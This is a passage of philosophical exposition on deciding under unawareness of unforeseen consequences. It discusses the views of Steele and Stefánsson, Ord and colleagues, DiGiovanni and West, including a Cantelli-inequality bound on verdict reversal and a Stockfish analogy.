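Planning for awareness growth means making a decision now while expecting to understand the situation better later. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a fairly standard Bayesian model can represent this expectation. Such planning might lead someone to keep money in reserve, set a date for reviewing the decision, or pay more for equipment that has other uses.

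New awareness may also reveal better options. The conservationist might later learn of a chemical that kills only the cactus. Unforeseen consequences can even strengthen the case for a decision already made, so they are not always reasons for caution. When Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, its leaders did not consider greenhouse gases, but avoiding those emissions turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower over coal.

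### Can unknown dangers justify any alarm?

Ord and colleagues argue that worrying about dangers nobody has named doesn't have to stop people from acting. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would. Not dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out.

Requiring a stated mechanism before taking a danger seriously works for pencils but is less satisfactory for new technology, because it excludes any danger nobody has conceived of. A track record can partly substitute for a mechanism as a reason for caution. Releasing a species into a new continent, unlike dropping a pencil, belongs to a class of actions that have often had bad surprises.

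The probability of an unforeseen disaster also has to be divided among all the possible disasters. Suppose a committee puts that probability at 5% for a new technology, and someone argues that the committee must take a specific disaster seriously because it might be the one. If there are a thousand equally plausible disasters, each gets 0.005%, and assigning more to this one requires evidence. People are likely to forget this because, as support theory predicts, describing a possibility in detail makes it seem more probable. The whole 5% can count in favor of general precautions, such as a trial or a reserve fund, because they may help with many of the possible disasters at once.

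Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value. In the original example, the risk would then be 90% of one in a billion plus 10% of one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still about a hundred times the report's figure.

### Unawareness in altruistic decisions

Paralysis is a more serious threat for people who want to do the most good overall, because almost any action has distant effects they have not considered. Suppose a campaign persuades people to eat less beef. Some of them will eat more chicken instead, and because chickens are much smaller than cows, more animals may end up in factory farms. Someone who learns this might reverse their opinion of the campaign, and a further consideration might reverse it again.

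Anthony DiGiovanni argues that such discoveries are evidence that more are coming. His argument resembles the pessimistic induction about science, in which the failure of past theories is evidence that current ones are false too. If the missing considerations could change the verdict, DiGiovanni thinks people have no well-defined expected value to act on and should suspend judgement about which action is better from an impartial point of view.

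Ben_West (2026) replies in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that people often already have the relevant facts but haven't worked out what follows from them. Someone may know that beef-eaters switch to chicken and that chickens are small without putting the two together. On this view, thinking longer reduces unawareness, and people can estimate when to stop.

Let v be the current estimate of how much better one action is than another. Let R be the expected square of the total change in that estimate if the person went on thinking forever. A rational person cannot predict which way further thought will push the estimate, since they would already have adjusted for it. Under that assumption, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives

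Pr(the verdict reverses) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

If v is 10 and R is 25, the chance of a reversal is at most 20%. If R is 400, the bound rises to 80%, and the person should keep thinking or accept that the choice is very uncertain. To estimate R, West suggests looking at how much recent thinking has changed the estimate. This assumes that people usually find the most important considerations first.

Chess programs do something like this. In one of West's examples, the program Stockfish extends its search because its top-ranked move has just changed. The move changes back two rounds later, and the program stops once the top-ranked move has stayed the same for three rounds. In the comments, Pedro Afonso objects that such rules work because developers tuned them on huge numbers of similar games, while the future may be unlike anything in the past. West answers that the inequality holds without any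 assumption about the distribution, but concedes that the estimate of R requires one.

That concession is a large one, because R measures how much people expect to change their minds, and someone unaware of their own blind spots will set it too low. The coin researcher who considered only biases of 0.5 and 0.7 would soon expect almost no further change, however long she thought about those two values. West's model fits the physician who forgot pneumonia much better than it fits Darwin, who lacked the right theory of heredity. West also accepts that an agent's best guess about the long-run future may be quite bad.

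Suspending judgement also has drawbacks. It gives no impartial reason to choose the contained trial over the immediate release, unless someone can show that the trial's advantages would remain after accounting for whatever is missing. The person still has to act, and may have to rely on duties to particular people or on effects that are easier to foresee.

West thinks altruists who have considered a question deeply rarely overlook something decisive that they could have worked out from facts they already had. In West's experience, the most convincing reversals came from new facts. A proper count of decisions could help settle the matter, but it would have to include those that were never reversed, and some of those may stand only because nobody has yet found the consideration that would overturn them.
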